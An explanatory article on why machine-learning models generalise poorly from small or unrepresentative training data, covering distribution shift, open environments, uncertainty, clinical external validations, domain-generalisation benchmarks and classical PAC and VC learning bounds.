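# Generalisation from small and unrepresentative training sets in open environments

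## What makes a training set small or unrepresentative, and what is an open environment?

Generalisation, in machine learning, is a model's ability to do well on cases outside its training data. It can fail for two reasons. The training set may have too few examples, so that chance strongly affects what the model learns. Or the examples may come from the wrong population, in which case collecting more of the same may not help. The two problems often occur together, and a high error rate alone is not enough to tell which one caused it.

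Most of the theory concerns supervised learning. A developer gathers examples, each pairing an input $x$ (a patient's age, symptoms and blood values, say) with a label $y$ (whether the patient has a certain disease). A learning algorithm then picks a model $f$, a function from inputs to labels, from a family of candidates. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction against the true label. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

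Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lay out the usual assumption about where the examples come from. They are independent draws from a single unknown probability distribution $P$ over input–label pairs, or "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). The risk of a model is its expected loss under $P$, and its empirical risk is its average loss on the $n$ training examples:

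$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)],\qquad \hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

With the zero-one loss, risk is the error rate. Nobody can compute the risk because $P$ is unknown, so learning algorithms commonly look for the model with the lowest empirical risk instead, which is called empirical risk minimisation. That model usually isn't the one with the lowest true risk, because the search tends to select models that happen to fit the quirks of the sample. Classical guarantees deal with that problem, but as Cuzzolin (2024) points out in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*, they also assume that the cases met in use come from the same distribution as the training data. That assumption is often false in deployment.

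### The sampling gap and the shift gap

Consider a constructed example. Clinic A trains a screening model on 200 of its patients, of whom 90% are young and 10% old. Clinic B then adopts the model, and half of B's patients are old. At both clinics the model's true error rate is 2% on young patients and 20% on old ones. Its risk is therefore

- at A: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%
- at B: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%

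The model is the same in both lines. Only the mix of patients differs.

Write $Q$ for the deployment distribution, here the patients of clinic B. The risk that matters to B splits into three terms:

$$R_Q(f)=\hat R(f)+\underbrace{\big[R_P(f)-\hat R(f)\big]}_{\text{sampling gap}}+\underbrace{\big[R_Q(f)-R_P(f)\big]}_{\text{shift gap}}.$$

As algebra this is trivial, but it keeps the two troubles apart. Suppose the model got 3 of its 200 training patients wrong, an empirical risk of 1.5%. Then the sampling gap is 2.3 points, the shift gap is 7.2 points, and 1.5 + 2.3 + 7.2 gives the 11% that B experiences. (The shift gap can also be negative. At a clinic with only young patients the same model would have a risk of 2%.)

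More data from A affects only the sampling gap. If A tests a fixed model on 200 new patients of its own, the measured error rate typically differs from 3.8% by about 1.4 points, which is one standard deviation, $\sqrt{0.038\times0.962/200}$. With 20,000 patients, it typically differs by about 0.14 points. The larger test would estimate the risk at A precisely, but that estimate would still be about 7.2 points too low for B. Training data are harder to analyse than new test data because the algorithm has already used them to choose the model. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains that a guarantee must then cover every model the algorithm might have chosen. The sampling gap still tends to shrink as $n$ grows, and formal bounds quantify the rate.

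Retraining on a larger training set yields a new model with its own shift gap. If A trained on 20,000 patients, it would have about 2,000 old ones instead of 20, and the model might well improve on them, which would help B too. But this depends on A having some old patients. If it had none, no amount of its data would determine how to label them. Zhao proves this using two possible worlds that have opposite labels in a region of inputs that $P$ never produces and $Q$ sometimes does, but agree everywhere else. Data from $P$ look identical in both worlds, so a learner with nothing else to go on must do badly in that region in at least one of them. Even if A does have old patients, errors on them carry only a tenth of the weight in its average, so a family of models too simple to fit both groups will fit the young better however large the sample.

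Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, applied a similar split to real data. They rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on the new pictures. With 10,000 new images, chance could explain about one point. Researchers' habit of tuning models against the old test set could also have inflated the old scores. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost slightly less, which is not the pattern expected from over-tuning. The likely cause was therefore a systematic difference between the two populations of images, despite the effort to match them.

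So a training set is unrepresentative only in relation to a particular population. A's 200 patients are a fair sample of A but a poor one of B. A million patients from A would be just as unrepresentative of B, while 20 patients drawn at random from B would be representative but far too few. Whether a set is too small depends on the question. Two hundred patients may be enough to estimate A's overall error rate roughly, but only 20 of them are old. If A tested the model on another 20 old patients, the measured error rate would typically differ from the true 20% by 9 percentage points. In about 7% of such tests, the model would make at most one mistake, giving a measured error rate of 5% or less.

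### How training and deployment populations come to differ

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) identifies two main causes of dataset shift. One is sample selection bias, a systematic flaw in how people collect or label the data. For example, social scientists can survey students at their own university more easily than prisoners, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. The other cause is a change of environment, in time or in place. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that predict electricity demand from past usage and weather, which fail as the climate changes and renewable sources spread. It also lists changes in how instruments record the same thing, such as different lighting or image resolution.

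Whatever the cause, the important question is which part of the distribution moved. Three pure cases have names.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, while the probability of each label given the input, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. The two clinics are an example if a patient with a given record is equally likely to be ill at either one. If the disease is more common in old age, clinic B will have more cases, but only because its patients are older.

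Label shift is a change in the class frequencies $P(y)$ while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(x\mid y)$, stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it prior probability shift. Suppose B were instead a referral centre where 30% of patients have the disease, against 5% at A, and that at both places 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy have some symptom. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a patient with the symptom has the disease is about 30% at A and about 77% at B. A model tuned to A's figure would send home many sick patients at B, even though the disease looks the same there.

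In concept shift, the rule that links inputs to labels changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. If B's doctors diagnose the disease at a lower blood value than A's, two patients with identical records can get different labels, and the difference can't be detected from A's data alone. Moreno-Torres and colleagues rate this the hardest of the three. Usage varies, and Tamang and colleagues also count the appearance of new classes as concept shift, but new classes are better treated separately because they call for different remedies.

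Which of these shifts is plausible depends on whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term covariate shift for problems where the inputs determine the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They reserve label shift for problems where the label produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. Medical screening mixes the two, since a disease causes a patient's symptoms but not their age. Zhao warns that naming a shift does not guarantee anything. A method for covariate shift works only if $P(y\mid x)$ is stable, and checking that generally takes labelled cases from $Q$.

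Most real shifts combine several kinds of change, so *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides the drop in performance among them. In one of its examples, a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict employment was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Part of such a drop may occur because familiar but difficult kinds of people are more common in Maryland, and reweighting the old data may then help. Part may come from kinds of people who were rare or absent in the West Virginia data, which calls for a survey of those people. Part may occur because demographics and employment are related differently in Maryland, in which case the developer needs fresh labels or better input variables.

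To separate these parts, Cai and colleagues compare the two populations on a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. For age group at the two clinics, their formula gives a shared population that is 79% young and 21% old, on which the model's risk is 5.7%. The gap of 7.2 points then divides into 1.9 points for the move from A's mix to the shared one, 5.3 points for the move from the shared mix to B's, and zero for a changed rule. The split between the first two figures is somewhat arbitrary, as Cai and colleagues concede of their method in general. The zero is more useful because it means that A's records on old patients are still valid evidence at B.

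### Open environments

All of these shifts leave the labels, inputs and measure of success unchanged. Zhou (2022), in *Open-environment Machine Learning*, also allows the task itself to change. In Zhou's terms, four things stay constant in a closed environment: the set of classes, the features that describe each case, the data distribution and the objective. In an open environment, any of them may change after training. Zhou's main example is a system that uses sensors among the trees to monitor a forest for disease.

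New classes appear when, for instance, an invasive insect brings a disease that the region has never had. A classifier with a fixed list of labels gets every such case wrong. If 5% of clinic B's patients had an illness missing from the list, the model's risk at B would be at least 5%, however well it did on everyone else. Ideally, the model would flag these cases, but Zhou notes that this is not always possible. Flagging works when members of the new class look more unusual than the outliers of the known classes.

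Features change when sensor batteries die or operators install new sensors. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) turns Zhou's four changes into formal test conditions for models of tabular data. It describes the usual stopgaps, which are to fill in missing values and discard new columns. If the old and new features have nothing in common, the old model is generally useless. Zhou mentions one way around this, which is to run both sets of sensors together briefly and learn a mapping from the new readings to the old.

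The data distribution also changes. For example, a monitor trained on summer data has to work in winter. Zhou considers a test distribution that differs from the training distribution but stays fixed to be an easier problem than one that keeps changing. A model can adapt to a changing distribution only if the change is restricted in some way, typically so that current observations resemble recent ones.

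Goals can change, for example when the operators have reached the accuracy they wanted and now care about saving energy. In the clinic, managers might decide that a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which would change the model's risk even though the model and the patients stay the same.

The three-term split handles some of these changes better than others. It still applies when a new class appears, which is an extreme shift where $Q$ gives positive probability to labels that have probability zero under $P$. When the features change, it applies only after someone decides how to feed the new inputs to the old model. When the goal changes, $R_P$ and $R_Q$ use different losses, so their difference combines a change in the world with a change in what people want.

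Zhou argues that simulating possible changes beforehand and training on the simulations requires at least a rough idea of what will change and how, which nobody has in most practical tasks. Zhou proposes the more modest goal of keeping the error rate very low on common cases and, with high probability, below a higher limit on rare or unforeseen ones.

### Randomness and ignorance

More information can reduce some kinds of uncertainty but not others. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain the distinction with a coin and a Swahili word. Nobody can do better than even odds when predicting a coin toss, because the outcome is random. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric. Someone who does not know whether "kichwa" means head or tail may also give even odds, but a dictionary would settle the question. This uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and is called epistemic. For a learned model, it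 includes doubt about whether the family of candidate models is suitable and whether the algorithm found a good member of it.

The 20% error rate on old patients could be irreducible, because the available measurements don't separate sick from healthy in old age, or reducible, because 20 examples were too few to learn the difference. We can't tell which from the error rate alone. The distinction also depends on which features are measured. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes that overlap on one feature can separate cleanly once a second is added, so a new blood test might make apparently irreducible error reducible.

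Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) are more critical in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They find that researchers use each term for several incompatible quantities, and that a two-way split cannot cover everything people want from it. They would start from a decision and its loss, define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, and define the reducible part as the amount new data would remove. They also stress that these quantities describe a model's predictions, which need not match reality. For example, a model's uncertainty about clinic B can be low even when its predictions there are wrong.

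In the textbook account, "more data" means more data from the same $P$. Thorough data on clinic A's patients can still leave us ignorant about clinic B's. To handle this kind of ignorance, Cuzzolin proposes assuming only that the training and deployment distributions both belong to some convex set of distributions, called a credal set. This still assumes a fixed list of possible inputs and labels. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about whether the variables, the categories and the class of models are adequate. A patient at B with an illness that is not on the model's list is an example.

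## How much accuracy do models lose outside the conditions they were trained in?

Models can lose almost no accuracy in new conditions, or more than 20 percentage points. Much of the evidence comes from external validations in medicine, in which researchers test a finished model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. They usually report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

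### Two hospital models

In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of health-record software, released an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain its later poor performance. Epic's documentation gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

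Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis alarm on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The alarm missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), yet went off for 18% of all hospitalisations, so only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the alarm caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

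Some of the fall to 0.63 is concept shift rather than a change of patients, because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently, and the same patient could count as a case under one definition and not the other. One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise.

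Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two systems and 0.815 on patients from a third, in Indiana.

The first figure was misleading. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1% of NIH's, so a rule that ignores the lungs and simply ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. Scored within one hospital system at a time, where that rule is useless, the network managed 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. By that standard it did no worse in Indiana. What it lost there was mainly the benefit of knowing which hospital an image came from. (Indiana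 had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the 0.815 is itself uncertain by about 0.07 either way.)

A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from the two hospital systems used for training. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature like this, which predicts the label in the sample but not elsewhere. Empirical risk minimisation does not penalise shortcuts, because they lower the training loss as much as a real sign of disease would. Collecting more X-rays from the same two hospitals would not help, because the shortcut would predict the label in those too.

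To check that the network used the difference in pneumonia rates, Zech and colleagues drew five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients per system. The cohorts had the same overall rate of pneumonia and differed only in how the cases were divided between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, new patients from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
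| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the network's score under its training conditions rose, its score in Indiana fell. Each Indiana figure is uncertain by about 0.1, so the exact order in the last column could be due to chance, but the widening gap between the columns is much too large to be explained that way.

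A model can also lose accuracy on new data from the institution that supplied its training data. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, trained a network to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the original collection and 0.67 on a second collection, which came from the same institution and ran eleven months longer.

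### WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which training and test conditions differ in ways that arise in real use. In one, a model must identify which of 182 species appears in photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras. The test cameras differ from the training cameras in lighting, angle, vegetation and the mix of animals. Macro F1, a score that gives rare and common species equal weight, fell from 47.0 on the training cameras to 31.0 on new ones. In another, a model looks for tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Accuracy fell from 93.2% at the training hospitals to 70.3% at a new one, probably in large part because laboratories stain their slides differently.

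The shift gap compares one model's accuracy on two populations, so it may partly reflect that one population is harder than the other. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting wheat heads in photographs of fields. Heads are harder to separate where wheat grows densely, so even a model trained on dense fields would make more mistakes there. The researchers therefore prefer to keep the test population fixed and change the training data. On images from new countries, a model trained only on the original countries scored 49.6%, while one whose training set included some images from the new countries scored 63.3%, so better data could recover 13.7 points.

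Training on the groups where a model does badly doesn't always improve its accuracy. Koh and colleagues also studied records of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Models did much worse for some racial groups and locations, and training specifically on those groups didn't help. The more likely explanation is that the data for these groups is noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

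WILDS leaves out that dataset and several others with small drops, including some shifts between product categories in Amazon reviews. This selection makes it poor evidence of how common losses are, though it is still good evidence of how large they can be. WILDS also shows that shifts can compound. In a task on classifying land use from satellite images, the accuracy gap between world regions appeared only when the models also had to handle images from later years.

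### Training for stable features

If a shortcut works at some hospitals and not at others, data from several hospitals might expose it. Domain generalisation applies this idea by training a model on data from several known domains, such as hospitals, cameras or countries, so that it does well in one it has never seen. The best-known method is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2019).

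IRM splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns features into a prediction. Write $R^e$ for the risk in training environment $e$. The method looks for

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) defines an invariant predictor as a model for which the same classifier is the best possible one in every environment, given the model's features.

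Suppose half the patients at every hospital are ill. A shadow on the lung agrees with the diagnosis 75% of the time everywhere, while a scanner mark agrees with it 90% of the time at hospital 1 and 80% at hospital 2. On equal amounts of data from both, the mark is right 85% of the time, so a model trained by empirical risk minimisation will rely on it. But the probability of illness given the mark is 0.9 at hospital 1 and 0.8 at hospital 2. With a loss that scores probabilities, no single classifier based on the mark is best at both, so the IRM constraint rules it out. The shadow satisfies the constraint because the probability of illness given the shadow is 0.75 at both. At a third hospital, where the mark agrees with the diagnosis only 10% of the time, a model that uses the mark is right for 10% of patients and one that uses the shadow is right for 75%.

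If the mark were 90% reliable at both training hospitals, it would pass IRM's test as easily as the shadow. IRM's main theorem therefore assumes that the training environments are sufficiently diverse. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the theorem covers only linear representations and linear classifiers. The exact optimisation problem is generally infeasible to solve, so in practice IRM adds a penalty to the training loss for features whose best classifier differs between environments.

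Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the four inventors of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), compared it with other methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They built DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, each with several domains, then held out one domain at a time and trained on the rest. They gave nine methods the same networks and the same budget of 20 random hyperparameter settings, and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total. On the held-out domains, plain training (empirical risk minimisation) averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2%. Plain training also beat the published results on four standard datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was due to a larger network, strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes), careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data.

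One objection is that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got the 67.0 and 66.0 by choosing the settings that did best on held-out data from the training domains. In the hospital example, a model using the mark would score 85% on such data and one using the shadow 75%, so the model that works elsewhere would be rejected. Something like this seems to have happened on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour corresponds to the mark. IRM scored 51.8% there and plain training 52.0%. When the settings were chosen using data from the hidden domain, IRM scored 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept that as a fair benchmark, since a real user has no such data, and they conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

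The objection has limits, though. Even with settings chosen on the hidden domain, IRM averaged about 1.8 points below plain training on the other six datasets. Koh and colleagues chose their settings on a third group of domains, such as cameras in neither the training nor the test set, and IRM did worse still. On the wildlife photographs it scored 15.1, against 31.0 for plain training. The one clear success in WILDS was toxic-comment detection, where giving extra weight to the worst-served group raised accuracy on that group from 56% to 70%. Every group in that task was already in the training data.

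A second objection is about the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves ask why anyone should expect a network to classify cartoons after seeing only photographs, when collecting a few labelled cartoons would be easier. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) instead blames the way the methods add a penalty to the training loss, which can worsen the model's fit to the training data and so its accuracy everywhere. It proposes reducing the penalty only among models that already fit the training data as well as possible. That would help if several such models exist and differ in how far they rely on shortcuts, but it can't when the best fit requires the shortcut, as in the hospital example.

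### Accuracy on the line

Plain training did well in DomainBed partly because the standard ways of raising accuracy in familiar conditions also raised it in new ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted many models' accuracy in new conditions against their accuracy in familiar ones. With suitably rescaled axes, the points often fell close to a straight line, both for variants of ImageNet and for the satellite and wildlife tasks in WILDS. Models still lost accuracy in new conditions, but the loss was predictable and their ranking stayed roughly the same, as Recht and colleagues had found with their rebuilt ImageNet test set. Where this pattern holds, a developer can choose between models using only data from familiar conditions.

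The correlation between accuracy in the training conditions and accuracy outside them doesn't always hold. Miller and colleagues found that it was much weaker on the tumour slides. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found cases where it reverses, and argued that earlier studies could have missed them by comparing too narrow a range of models. The five pneumonia cohorts show a similar reversal, although there the training data varied as well as the model. Shortcuts like the scanner mark explain why this happens. If models differ mainly in how much they rely on a shortcut, and the shortcut fails in new conditions, the model that was most accurate in the training conditions will be the least accurate in the new ones.

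In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues used this to criticise the benchmarks. A test of whether a method avoids shortcuts has to include a shift that breaks them, and on such a test accuracy in the training conditions should not strongly predict accuracy elsewhere. On most popular benchmarks, it does. If they are right, DomainBed's result is a sound measurement but is little evidence of whether IRM and similar methods would help against a harmful shortcut. The WILDS tumour slides, where the correlation is weak, are a better test in this respect, and IRM did not beat plain training there either (64.2% against 70.3%, with large variation between runs).

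### Sepsis prediction after local training

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, lets each hospital system tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. Local tuning may not explain all of the improvement, because Epic also replaced the regression formula with a more flexible model built from decision trees. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

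To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so a threshold copied from one would work badly at the other. Even with the threshold set for each site, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Some of this variation comes from which patients are included in the test. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the new version, trained on about 250,000 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts and tested on 198,494 later ones. Its AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. The model can easily rank them below the seriously ill, which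 raises the overall AUC much as pooling two hospitals did for pneumonia.

Measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. With the same model and the same patients, Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. The unit of scoring matters too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports 0.86 for the new version when each patient counts once, and 0.62 when each of its repeated predictions counts separately. These differences are as large as many of the losses that researchers attribute to a new hospital, so an external validation is hard to interpret unless it uses the same definition and scoring as the original evaluation.

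These results don't show that the new model would stay accurate at a new hospital without tuning. All four health systems had tuned it first, so Wong, Currey and colleagues have no accuracy figure for the untuned model.

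## How many examples does a guarantee need when the sample is representative?

If the training examples come from the population where the developer will use the model, then $P$ and $Q$ are the same, the shift gap is zero, and only the sampling gap remains. Zhao describes the classical question as how large a sample must be before empirical risk minimisation comes close to the best model in its class. The answer depends mostly on how many models the algorithm could have picked. If there are 100 candidates and one of them is perfect, 100 examples are enough to guarantee an error rate below 8%. For a large neural network, the same reasoning often gives no guarantee even with a million examples.

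All these guarantees hold with a stated confidence, here 95%. If many developers each drew their own training set from $P$ and ran the same algorithm, the bound would hold for at least 95% of them, and the rest would have drawn a misleading sample. This confidence level is the "probably" in "probably approximately correct" (PAC), the field's name for such results.

### A finite list of models

A single model, fixed in advance, with a true error rate above $\varepsilon$ gets a random example right with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$. It therefore gets all $n$ independent examples right with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. For example, a model that is wrong 20% of the time has an 11% chance of a perfect score on 10 examples and almost no chance of one on 100.

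A learning algorithm looks at many models, though, and keeps the one that scores best. If 100 models each have a 20% error rate and make their mistakes independently, at least one of them will almost certainly get a perfect score on 10 examples. The standard way to allow for this is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. For a class $\mathcal F$ of $|\mathcal F|$ models, the chance that any model with risk above $\varepsilon$ gets a perfect score is therefore at most $|\mathcal F|\,e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting this equal to the permitted failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

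$$R_P(\hat f)\le\frac{\ln|\mathcal F|+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

for any model $\hat f$ that makes no training errors. With 100 models and 95% confidence, the numerator is $\ln 100+\ln 20\approx 7.6$. The bound is 0.76 for 10 examples and 0.076 for 100.

This only helps if some model in the class is perfect, so that the algorithm can always find one with no training errors. Learning theorists call this assumption realisability. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) names realisability and a finite class as the two usual simplifications, then extends the bounds to a set of possible data sources.

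Without a perfect model, a different inequality is needed. Hoeffding's inequality states that for one fixed model, the empirical and true risks differ by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. By the union bound, the chance of such a gap for any model in the class is at most $2|\mathcal F|e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this to $\delta$ gives $t=\sqrt{(\ln|\mathcal F|+\ln(2/\delta))/2n}$. The algorithm's choice may look better than it is by $t$, and the best model in the class may look worse than it is by $t$, so the choice can be worse than the best by at most $2t$:

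$$R_P(\hat f)\le\min_{f\in\mathcal F}R_P(f)+\sqrt{\frac{2\,(\ln|\mathcal F|+\ln(2/\delta))}{n}}.$$

With 100 models and 10 examples, the last term is 1.29, which makes the guarantee vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1. With 100 examples, the term falls to 0.41.

| Examples | Error rate at most, if a perfect model is in the class | Excess over the best model at most, otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.29 |
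| 100 | 0.076 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.0076 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.00076 | 0.041 |

Halving the bound takes twice as many examples in the middle column and four times as many in the last column. The developer would need about 2,900 examples, rather than 100, to bring the excess down to 0.076.

Adding models has a comparatively small effect, because the guarantee depends on their number only through its logarithm. Going from 100 models to a million raises the middle column's figure for 100 examples from 0.076 to 0.17.

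### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Most classes are infinite, which makes $\ln|\mathcal F|$ infinite and the bounds above useless. For example, a rule that diagnoses a disease whenever some blood value exceeds a threshold has one version for every possible threshold. But many thresholds make identical predictions on a finite sample. A threshold can fall in at most 201 places among the blood values of 200 patients, so all the thresholds together produce at most 201 different sets of predictions.

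The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of rules is the largest number $d$ of inputs that the class can label in all $2^d$ possible ways. Threshold rules have VC dimension 1 because they can call a single patient either ill or healthy, but can never call a patient with a lower value ill and one with a higher value healthy. Rules that compare a weighted sum of $k$ measurements with a threshold have VC dimension $k+1$. When $n$ exceeds $d$, the class can label $n$ inputs in at most $(en/d)^d$ ways, which is far fewer than $2^n$ for large $n$.

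To turn this count into a guarantee, the proof imagines a second sample of the same size and compares the model's errors on the two. Only predictions on those $2n$ inputs matter, so the union bound can run over a finite number of labellings. One standard version of the result is

$$R_P(f)\le\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{d\,(\ln(2n/d)+1)+\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}+\frac1n\quad\text{for every }f\in\mathcal F.$$

If clinic A fits a weighted sum of 10 measurements to its 200 patients, then $d=11$ and the bound on the sampling gap is about 0.53. Even with an empirical risk of 1.5%, the clinic could guarantee only an error rate below 54%, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. With 10,000 patients the gap is at most about 0.10.

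VC dimension ignores the data, so it has to allow for the worst possible distribution of inputs. Rademacher complexity uses the inputs that the developer actually has. Give each training input $x_i$ a random sign $\sigma_i$, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and measure how closely the best model in the class can match the signs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big],$$

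where $f$ also outputs +1 or −1. A single fixed model scores zero on average, since it can't anticipate random signs. A class that can fit any labelling of these inputs scores 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model's error rate is at most its empirical risk plus $\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}(\mathcal F)$ plus $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$. So if the class can fit pure noise on the training inputs, the bound is vacuous.

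### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a guarantee for a learner that considers every possible model. Suppose there are $2n$ equally likely inputs, and a fair coin toss decides the correct label of each. A training set of $n$ examples covers at most half of the inputs. On the others, any learner is right half the time on average, because the labels it has seen carry no information about the ones it hasn't. Its expected error rate is therefore at least 25%. Since that is an average over all labellings, the learner must do at least that badly on some labelling, even though a perfect model for that labelling exists.

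The finite-class bound leads to the same conclusion. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow about a million possible patient records, and there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ ways to label them. The natural logarithm of that number is about 727,000, so the realisable bound is vacuous until the sample has roughly 727,000 examples, about 70% of the number of possible records.

A learner therefore has to rule out some models or prefer some to others before seeing the data, and that choice has to suit the problem. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) note in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* that learning from real data sets is possible because they have a great deal of structure. Guarantees based on finite classes or VC dimension rule out every model outside a chosen class and treat those inside it equally.

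### Why the classical bounds fail for neural networks

Exclusion doesn't work well for neural networks, because the classes are enormous. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) explains that a network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of parameters, so the bound needs at least as many examples as parameters. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, 72 units in a fully connected first layer are enough to make the bound vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy also tried the best available Rademacher bounds, which depend on the size of a network's weights rather than their number, but these were vacuous too for networks trained in the ordinary way on real data.

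Zhang, Bengio, Hardt, Recht and Vinyals ran the experiment that prompted Dziugaite and Roy's work. They trained networks with millions of parameters on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The networks reached almost zero training error and still did well on test images. When they replaced the labels with random ones and trained again, the networks again reached almost zero training error, and training took only slightly longer.

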